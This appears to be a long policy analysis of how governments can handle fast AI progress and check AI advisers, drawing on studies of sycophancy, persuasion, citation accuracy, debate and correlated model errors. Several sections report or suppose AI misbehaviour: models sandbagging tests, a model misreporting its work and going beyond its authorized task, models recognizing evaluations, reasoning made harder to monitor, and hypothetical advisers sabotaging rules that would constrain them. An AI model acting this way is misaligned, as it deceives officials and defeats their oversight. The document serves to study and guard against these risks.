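People also remain part of the automated work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of its agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. The agents might have succeeded at some of these tasks without help, but someone had to be available. This limit may not last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and need less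 human supervision. Such a system would speed up the analysis in the 100-day process, but the analysis already takes only 1.4 days.

### How far the software evidence carries over

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, so a government's output might not rise by the same 30%. But the same limit probably applies, because officials who approve policies have limited hours, just as code reviewers do.

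In some ways governments are likely to fare worse than the company he and his colleagues studied, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. They regard its gains as closer to an upper limit than an average. The gain from adopting AI was small and statistically insignificant in the company's older code, and most legislation has to fit into a body of old law. The company could also replace human reviewers with software fairly safely because programmers can often undo a bad change quickly, which a government can't do with a bad treaty. A code reviewer only has to judge whether a change works, while a legislature's vote also gives a law its authority.

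Governments have the advantage of needing fewer decisions than software companies do. A software company may want thirty new features, but thirty AI-written bills on the same subject would only give officials more to review. If officials used AI to produce one much better bill, governance could improve without more laws.

### Checking everything or handing over power

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes a dilemma for anyone who relies on AI labor during crunch time. Checking everything the AI systems do delays the work, but letting them work at full speed without checking everything may give them the power to take over.

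Software developers are already arguing about a milder version of this problem. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one side sees human review as the obstacle to companies getting the full benefit of AI, and the other wants people to stay accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company on the first side, went as far as telling its AI agents that people must not review code.

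Cotra wants AI companies to report what share of their code AI both wrote and reviewed, because it would show how much authority they have given AI systems. The company that He and colleagues studied gives some idea of how fast that share can rise. Less than a year after the order, AI was writing about 90% of its pull requests, and nearly a third of all pull requests had no human reviewer. The company's target measured output, so it did not track the loss of human review.

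An official who has time to check 20 AI-written briefings a week can check all of them if 20 arrive, 20% if 100 arrive, and 2% if 1,000 arrive. At the higher volumes, the official may still sign every briefing, but in practice the AI system has made most of the decisions.

The dilemma is less severe when checking work is much faster than doing it, as with confirming that a cited law exists. It is worst for strategic questions that people find hard to judge even with plenty of time. Cotra hopes that better techniques for aligning, controlling and understanding AI systems will let people rely on the systems' work without examining all of it. For now, she treats the dilemma as a central unsolved problem of the plan.

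### Whether agreement is scarcer than analysis

A stronger objection is that governments mostly lack agreement and authority, not research. If analysis takes 20 of the 100 days, then $p = 0.2$, and even instant analysis would make the process only 1.25 times faster. The competition between AI companies that Cotra describes supports this view, because a better report on the dangers wouldn't stop rivals from overtaking a company that slowed down alone.

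The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is good evidence for the objection. Negotiators finished the text thirty years ago, and a worldwide network of stations now monitors for nuclear explosions. But the treaty can't enter into force until every country on a specified list ratifies it, and two of those countries, the United States and China, have signed but not ratified. Faster analysis would probably have made no difference. The PATRIOT Act also supports the objection, because it shows that Congress can pass a major law within weeks when enough members want one.

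But the same law shows why research matters before there is agreement. Several of its surveillance powers came from earlier proposals that Congress had declined to pass. When legislators suddenly wanted to act, they used the drafts available. If an AI disaster created a similar demand for action, governments might have a few weeks in which almost any plausible bill could pass, so having a good one ready would matter a great deal.

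Analysis can also help create agreement. Before 1963, talks on banning all nuclear tests had stalled, partly over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. Negotiators then left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad, and quickly agreed to ban the rest. The Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn had also made both leaders more willing to compromise, but they might still have failed to agree without terms that both sides could verify.

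The objection therefore holds for conflicts where the parties understand each other and want incompatible things, and for decisions that only a particular body has the authority to make. It is weaker where the parties would accept a deal that nobody has yet found or knows how to verify. AI labor could help a lot in those cases, but the parties and the AI system may all be unable to tell in advance which kind of case they are in.

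### Rules agreed in advance

One remedy is to make decisions before the emergency. Chan and colleagues argue that governments need to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress in an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. A legislature could decide now that once AI doubles the pace of a company's progress, the company must get a regulator's approval before expanding its automated research. The 100 days of analysis and bargaining would then happen in advance, and during the explosion officials would only have to confirm that the company had crossed the threshold and issue an order.

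The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a trigger of this kind. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to ensure that the sanctions returned, but not to prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The trigger produced a decision quickly, but Iran, Russia and China rejected it as unlawful and did not agree to follow it.

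A trigger also depends on a measurement that people may dispute. In 2026, estimates of Anthropic's pace fell on both sides of the company's own threshold. If billions of dollars depended on the measurement, the dispute could last longer than an ordinary policy debate. A law could reduce this problem by naming who decides and attaching milder duties to lower thresholds. For example, a company might have to admit inspectors at 1.5 times the normal pace and stop expanding at 2 times, unless it could prove the estimate was wrong.

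Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would apply even if people disagreed about whether an explosion had begun, though officials would still need an accepted measure of capability. Neither kind of rule helps with problems that nobody foresaw, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the new weapons to be among them.

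### Sorting and delegating decisions

Another remedy is tiered review, which reserves the slowest and most careful scrutiny for the most important decisions. He and colleagues advise software companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and to keep track of the code that people no longer examine. A government could do the same with policy decisions. If junior officials could settle 26 of the 30 that arrive each month, the cabinet committee would have 4 left, which is as many as it can handle.

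This works only if someone sorts the decisions correctly. A rule about how companies label their training runs might look routine and still determine whether a treaty can be enforced. Companies would also have reason to design requests that just avoid full review. Checking a random sample of the lower tier would help expose repeated abuse, though it could easily miss a single important mistake.

Wider delegation would let AI systems settle some matters themselves, where the law allows. This is the only remedy for the queue whose capacity grows with AI, but it also leads directly to the second half of Cotra's dilemma. A government could limit the danger by making AI decisions temporary, so that each took effect at once but lapsed after 60 days unless a person confirmed it. The confirmations would then form their own queue. If people could review only 4 a month, they would have to let the rest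 lapse or approve them unread. Delegation therefore best suits decisions that people can easily reverse and don't each need to confirm.

### Slowing AI development

The remaining option is to slow AI progress so that human institutions have less to catch up with. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. How much the extra time would help depends on how many decisions institutions have to make in it.

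Suppose an intelligence explosion would require 360 decisions in 12 months, and a slowdown would spread them over 24. Suppose also that tiered review would send only a quarter of them to the cabinet committee, which can still settle 4 a month.

| Remedy | Decisions for the committee | Months available | Arrivals per month | Does the committee keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 12 | 30 | No |
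| Tiered review | 90 | 12 | 7.5 | No |
| Slower AI | 360 | 24 | 15 | No |
| Both | 90 | 24 | 3.75 | Yes |

Neither an extra year nor tiered review would be enough alone. Together they would barely keep the backlog from growing without limit, and with so little spare capacity, individual decisions could still take months.

Slowing AI also takes more than restricting one model. In August 2026, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but they increased their use of other models enough to offset about 85% of the drop. This evidence covers one week at one company, and the rule was meant to improve security rather than slow research. Still, it suggests that limiting particular models would mostly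 shift research to other models unless the limit also covered the freed computing power. A government could try requiring companies to use that computing power for safety or governance work, much as Cotra proposes.

A slowdown also has drawbacks. It would delay medical advances and other benefits, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers to hold back every company except the one it favored. It would also depend on political agreement, which is scarce according to the political objection. Governments would have to settle the terms before the explosion or during its first months, when the committee's queue was already growing. They would then have to use the time they gained, and the thirty years since negotiators finished the test-ban treaty show that time alone may not be enough.

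## How AI advice can mislead

However much time a slowdown bought, officials would spend part of it acting on advice they couldn't fully check. Take the law that would make companies report how far they have automated their research. Legislators have to set its threshold, and they might ask an AI adviser built by one of the companies the law would cover. The advice could go wrong for several unrelated reasons:

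| What goes wrong | How it could spoil the reporting law | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error | The adviser misstates how companies measure automation, and the threshold rests on the mistake | Deployed systems |
| Over-reliance | Officials who would have admitted they didn't know adopt the adviser's figure | Experiments |
| Sycophancy | A minister who favors a high threshold hears mostly reasons for one | Deployed systems, mainly in personal advice |
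| Built-in slant | The developer trains its model to argue for a high threshold | Deployed chatbots on other political subjects; for AI regulation, a prediction |
| Sabotage | A model with aims of its own leaves out the clause that would expose it | Related behavior in tests; in policy advice, a prediction |
| Shared error | Many legislatures use one model and copy the same loophole | Small tests; in lawmaking, a prediction |

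### Confident errors and the habit of accepting them

A language model usually answers a question even if its training data didn't cover it, and its guesses read much like facts. Claude Code's update of Hall's postal voting study gave exact-looking estimates without mentioning that the law behind them had changed. An error like that does harm only if people act on it, so the risk depends on how readily they do.

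*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely describe in writing, so the model got almost all of them wrong. In the third experiment, people without AI declined 17% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 1%. The share of correct answers was 28% without AI and 10% with it, but average confidence was more than twice as high with AI.

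Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. When they gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI asked for its advice slightly less often and got 17% right, but they still declined only 2% of the questions. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. Among participants who weren't paid for accuracy, it reduced the share of declined questions from 35% to 1%.

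For the reporting law, the right answer may well be "we don't know yet." An official who concluded this could commission a measurement before setting the threshold, but an official with a fluent AI adviser might use the adviser's number instead.

The film questions were written to make the model fail, so the study doesn't show how often real advice is wrong. The ten cents at stake was also tiny compared with a minister's reputation. And people don't accept all advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants followed moral advice from AI less often when its justification was bad. That is only partly reassuring, because language models are good at writing plausible justifications for wrong answers.

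### Agreeing with the minister

Models learn sycophancy in training because developers adjust them partly according to how people rate their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users too much. The company thought its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training had contributed.

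*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models, which developers have since replaced, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes where readers of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models took the user's side 51% of the time.

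In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI system or a more candid one. Those who got the sycophantic system rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the system more. Cheng and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint of the study that the sycophantic system was less likely to bring up the other person's point of view. This omission would matter in treaty talks, where much of the advice a minister needs is about the rival government's point of view.

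Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 everyday conversations in which people asked Claude what to do. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's advice and 9% when they didn't. An official who argues with a similar AI adviser may win its agreement by persistence alone. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used another Claude model to do the grading.

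Agreement from a sycophantic adviser is weak evidence, and the danger lies in treating it as strong. Suppose a minister thinks a proposed threshold is as likely to be bad as good. A candid adviser approves 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. A sycophantic one approves 95% of the good and 80% of the bad. After hearing "yes", the minister should believe the proposal is good with probability

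$$\text{candid: } \frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.20} \approx 82\% \qquad \text{sycophantic: } \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 54\%$$

A minister who mistakes the second adviser for the first will feel sure of a proposal that is barely better than a coin toss.

Sycophantic advice can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting share prices and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and in some tasks they then discussed the choice with an AI system, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations moved people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to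 predict the result, 82% expected the opposite.

Making the system more sycophantic weakened this effect, but people who used that version still ended up no further apart than people who had no AI. They also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, which suggests that users like agreement only up to a point.

These results don't contradict the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, because those compared a sycophantic system with a candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic system with no adviser. An agreeable adviser may still mention an objection the user had overlooked, though a candid one would press it harder. A minister who already has candid staff fits neither comparison, and could be worse off listening to the AI system instead of their staff.

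### Slant and persuasion

Developers can also change a model's advice on purpose. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship dilemmas to make it less sycophantic, and in tests its relationship advice was sycophantic half as often as that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't tell how much of the drop came from that training. But a developer could use the same method to make a model's advice slightly more favorable to light regulation, and users would have no obvious way to notice.

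Cruder slants have already appeared in public. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Chinese regulations require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and in January 2025 journalists found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Users spotted both quickly, but it would be much harder to catch a model that gave the objections to a strict threshold an extra paragraph.

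An AI adviser with a side to argue could be very persuasive. In June 2026, researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems instructed to change people's minds. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

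The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

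The AI seems to have beaten the human debaters by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made around 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, that number fell to about 12. It then did no better than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by that point.

The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

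In the last experiment, AI competed with professional fundraisers to persuade participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found that an AI system without such instructions had no detectable effect on giving. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to split the £97 prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. When it named a figure in conversation with people who might win the money, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. The two experiments differed in their models, charities and sums of money, but they suggest that an adviser's influence depends heavily on whether someone has given it a goal.

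Officials may be harder to persuade than survey participants. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), and a minister normally hears from several advisers. AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. But a legislature may vote within days of getting the advice and can't easily undo the vote when opinions shift back.

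Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to persuasive AI wouldn't remove the problem. If companies and regulators argued over the reporting law using the same models, the developers could still influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

### Sabotage

Unlike this kind of slant, which serves people's aims, sabotage would serve the model's own. Carlsmith distinguishes spoiling the work a model hands over from withholding better work, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is harder to catch because everything the model writes can be true. A model trying to avoid scrutiny could write three sound drafts of the reporting law and leave out a fourth that would make hidden automation easy to detect.

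An AI system might sabotage only its work on AI, which Carlsmith calls differential sabotage. Years of excellent tax advice from that system would reveal little about the danger. Carlsmith doesn't claim that models will develop aims that lead to this. Such aims may not arise in the systems people want to use, or developers may find and remove them.

Parts of this scenario have occurred in tests. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, let several models read that a high arithmetic score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. A few of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then deliberately gave wrong answers. The reporting law would create a similar incentive by attaching consequences to what a model can do.

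A more recent warning concerns GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes the September 28 decision to shelve the model, which The Wall Street Journal reported first. In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor, and in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

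An AI adviser might misreport its work, for example by claiming to have read all 400 responses to a public consultation when it had read only 60. Legislators would then be overconfident about what the public wanted. An adviser might also exceed its authority, for example by pasting a confidential draft into an outside service to get a second opinion.

Neither fault proves that the model had aims of its own. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to train for persistence without losing restraint. The company planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

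OpenAI caught these faults before release, so they are evidence of how models behave in tests rather than in use as advisers. But a more capable model was less honest than its predecessor, so an office that upgrades its adviser can't assume the advice will become more trustworthy.

### The same mistake in many offices

Consulting a second AI model protects an official from bad advice only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to three rival companies' models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Hall's lab found a similar failure in Japan, where every model recommended the same party to left-leaning voters because the major news outlets block AI models. In both cases the models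 lacked the same information, so asking another one wouldn't have helped. These examples cover only one film question and one election, which is too little to establish how common the problem is.

If many legislatures rely on the same AI model, a single mistake could end up in all their laws. Suppose 20 legislatures each ask an AI adviser to define "automated research", and each adviser has a 10% chance of proposing a definition with a serious loophole. On average, two of the 20 laws will have a loophole. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than half the laws have one is less than one in a million. If all 20 legislatures use one model that gives them the same answer, there is a 10% chance that every law has the same loophole.

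Independent errors would also be easier to find, because the two faulty laws would differ from the other 18. If all 20 laws shared an error, officials might take their agreement as a sign that the laws were right. Two governments that used the same model to design inspections for a treaty could both miss the same way of cheating.

### Why advice about governing AI is especially exposed

AI can give doctors and investors bad advice for all these reasons too, but its advice about AI governance is riskier, partly because the AI may have a stake in the rules. If a law attached duties to a threshold as hard to measure as Anthropic's, a small change in the threshold's definition could decide whether a company had to stop expanding its research. A legislature that asked that company's model to write the definition would be taking advice from an interested party.

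A model that relied on companies' own publications could lean toward their view even if no company had instructed it to. The rules it advises on might also cover the model itself, for example by setting out when people must shut it down. If the model had preferences about its own future, they would be most likely to affect its advice on rules like these.

Errors in governance also take a long time to discover. A badly chosen threshold may cause no visible trouble until a company has automated most of its research without crossing it. If an office makes 30 decisions a month with the same faulty adviser, a fault discovered after one day affects about one decision, while one discovered after a year affects 360.

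By the time a model has a record that officials can judge, the developer will probably have replaced it. Officials would always be judging AI advisers by the records of earlier versions, and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra show that an earlier version can be a poor guide to a later one.

### Whether human advisers are any better

Ministers have always had advisers who flattered them, made mistakes or served someone else's interests. An imperfect AI adviser can still be worth using, so it should be judged by whether it misleads people more than those advisers do.

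The comparison between AI and human advisers holds fairly well for flattery. In the lottery experiment, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the participant wanted to do, but so did 47% of the human ones. Both kinds rarely challenged participants outright. Participants also considered the more agreeable advisers less manipulative, whether they were human or AI. The paper criticizes Cheng and colleagues for taking most of their human advice from Reddit, where people like to argue, which may have made AI look worse by comparison. But its own human advisers were paid strangers who wrote about 65 words each, and a civil servant hoping for promotion might flatter a minister much more than they did.

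People also share mistakes. In 2002, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the intelligence services of several allies believed much the same. Human persuaders aren't reliably more truthful than AI models either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the people in their study and others were far less accurate.

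AI advisers are easier to correct and test than human ones. Anthropic roughly halved one kind of flattery between two versions of a model, and nobody could make the same change in a civil service. Officials can also test an AI adviser on thousands of cases before they rely on it.

The comparison between AI and human advisers is weaker on interests. Officials usually know who pays a lobbyist and can discount the advice accordingly, but they can't easily find out what a developer rewarded when training a model. A model also has no career to lose if it misleads a minister, whereas a human adviser risks their career and perhaps prosecution.

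AI advisers differ most clearly from human ones in scale. A dishonest aide misleads one minister and has to get past colleagues who may notice, whereas a change to a widely used model reaches every office that relies on it, possibly on the same day. Twenty copies of a model that aimed to weaken a reporting law would all share that aim without communicating, while twenty human advisers with the same aim would have to find one another and agree on a plan, and any of them could reveal it.

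## Checking AI advice and limiting delegation

Officials often rely on experts whose work they couldn't reproduce, though they can test that work in other ways. Suppose an AI adviser recommends that the reporting law apply once AI leads 40% of a company's research, and supports the figure with a long report. The minister's staff can't repeat the analysis, but they can follow its references, test the adviser on other questions, consult a rival model, or read how the adviser reached its answer. Each check misses some bad advice, so the government also has to choose which decisions an AI system may make.

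### Tracing the sources

The simplest check is to open a cited source and see whether it supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models that researched questions on the web and wrote reports with links. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but those pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. Staff who checked only that the links worked and looked relevant would have missed most of the problem.

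When the team raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 steps to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. On this evidence, a report that draws on a hundred pages needs more checking than one that draws on two, even though it may look more trustworthy.

The method may exaggerate the failures. If a passage had a single link at the end, the software applied it to every earlier sentence without its own link, even though it may not have been meant to support them all. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another measure, which put citation accuracy between 78% and 94% for two commercial systems.

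Staff could ask a second AI system to do the checking, but automated checkers disagree too. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. On 208 claims that people had already labeled, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but rejected three quarters of the supported ones.

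Goo and colleagues propose calibrating a checker against human judgments. Suppose an office wants to catch 90% of unsupported citations, and its staff have found 99 of them by hand. The checker scores how well each one is supported, and the office flags any new citation that scores no higher than the 90th lowest of the 99. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so the office has a 90% chance of catching it. This works even with a mediocre checker, though it will also flag many sound citations. The guarantee fails if the new citations are harder to judge than the ones in the sample.

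Even a perfect check of a report's sources won't reveal what the report leaves out. For example, the citations for the 40% threshold could all be accurate and still all come from companies that the law would cover.

### Questions with known answers

Staff can also give the adviser questions they have already answered, such as how many companies an existing law covers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way, using 1,042 legal questions and no web access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model averaged more than about 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on questions that needed a written answer.

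The two scores ranked the models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94). A quick multiple-choice test is therefore a good way to choose an adviser, but it doesn't show how far to trust the one chosen. The written scores come from an automatic comparison with an expert's answer, so 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right. But only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong rule or made up. An adviser with access to a legal database should do better.

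Staff can't judge whether an answer is correct by how well it addresses the question. Across 11,055 written answers, the two had almost no correlation (0.08).

Known-answer tests are less informative if the model recognizes them and behaves differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo Research's tests of the model for deception. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehavior in these tests wasn't strong evidence about its alignment. An office could make its tests harder to recognize by mixing them into ordinary work, such as by asking for a summary of an old consultation that staff have already read in full. The office still couldn't test the most important recommendation this way, because nobody knows the right threshold.

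### Scored track records

Advice often contains predictions that staff can record and score later, such as how many companies will cross the 40% threshold within a year. A useful record takes a long time to build. If an adviser gets 18 of its first 20 yes-or-no predictions right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is still about 70% to 97%.

Testing AI models on past events is quicker but less reliable. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 questions that had already resolved. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. Without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training, they ranged from 0.212 to 0.248. The correction probably goes too far, because it removed every question that all three models had answered correctly with great confidence, and some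 of those were probably just easy. Still, an office that saw only the original scores could have thought these models much better at forecasting than they were.

Staff can also use a record to find and correct a bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These models are old, and a newer one may have a different bias or none. An office that changes models should therefore run the old and new models side by side for a while before it relies on the new one.

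### Opposing advisers

Another method, which researchers call debate, is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides while an official judges. The idea is that a false claim should be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its flaws.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people made judgments before and after reading AI arguments. Each person chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, such as whether "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) raises safety concerns. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements in three short turns, and the person chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead had a single AI adviser, assigned by the researchers to argue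 for either the true or the false statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate is smaller than it looks, because the judges started below the 50% they would get by guessing between two statements and finished less than 8 points above it. More confident judges were more reliable, though. Among those who had read a debate, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they were only about a quarter of the group.

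Several judges did better than one. Accuracy reached 65.3% when people's answers were combined, with more weight given to the confident ones. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. A minister could therefore ask several officials to read the debate and vote independently before they discuss it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied people judging claims about COVID-19 and also found that debate worked better than a single adviser, including for people skeptical of the scientific consensus.

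Debate became unreliable when weaker AI models replaced the human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Debate may also work less well as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of four oversight games, in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the system under review became stronger.

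Debate also doesn't help when both sides share a mistaken assumption. Two advisers could argue skillfully about whether the threshold should be 40% or 60% without mentioning that a company can choose how to count its research.

### Models from different developers

Shared mistakes make a second or third opinion less valuable, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

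$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all three fail together, perhaps because they learned the same false claim. To keep each adviser's overall accuracy at 90%, let $r$ be its accuracy the rest of the time. Then $0.95r = 0.9$, so $r \approx 0.947$, and the majority is right with probability

$$0.95 \times \left(r^3 + 3r^2(1-r)\right) \approx 0.942$$

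The shared failure roughly doubles the majority's error rate, from 2.8% to 5.8%. It also changes what agreement means:

| | Independent errors | 5% chance of failing together |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| Majority is right when all three agree | 99.9% | 94.2% |
| Majority is right when they split two to one | 90.0% | 94.7% |

A unanimous answer is almost certainly right if the AIs' errors are independent. The shared failure makes a unanimous answer slightly less reliable than a split one, because whenever it occurs, all the AIs give the same wrong answer.

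Adding more advisers helps little. Five would give a correct majority 94.9% of the time, and no number of advisers could exceed 95%. Cutting the chance of a shared failure to 1% would raise the figure for three advisers to 96.7%. An office should therefore put more effort into giving its advisers different information, such as regulators' unpublished files, than into adding a fourth or fifth model.

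Real models do share errors. In the Colombian test, when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. Given their average accuracy of about 75%, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, because the best model alone did better. But only four of the 15 models beat the vote, so voting would still be a reasonable choice for an office that didn't know which model was best.

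Errors are also correlated in forecasting, where Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three companies' models, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so the correlation may increase as models improve. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models it tested all got six of 46 science questions wrong.

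Disagreement is still useful because staff then know that at least one model is wrong and have competing arguments to check. But asking many models doesn't guarantee that one of them will give the right answer. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer about as often.

### The model's stated reasoning

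Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps can reveal problems that don't appear in the answer. For example, an AI adviser might justify the 40% threshold with data in its report, but write in its chain of thought that the minister seems to want a high number.

Monitoring a model's reasoning has recently become a less dependable check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there.

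According to the accompanying system card, part of the decline occurred in ordinary tests, where nobody had asked the model to hide anything. Astra often wrote shorter reasoning than Sol, sometimes almost none, because it can do more without writing out its steps. In two sets of tests, researchers changed the task in a way that influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In one of these sets, which concerned patients' opinions about health questions, Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers more often than Sol did. Staff should therefore compare the reasoning with the answer and not assume that the reasoning reveals more.

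To measure how well models control their reasoning, the researchers told them to write it in a particular way, for example without certain words. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When told to underperform, Astra could also do so without the monitors noticing.

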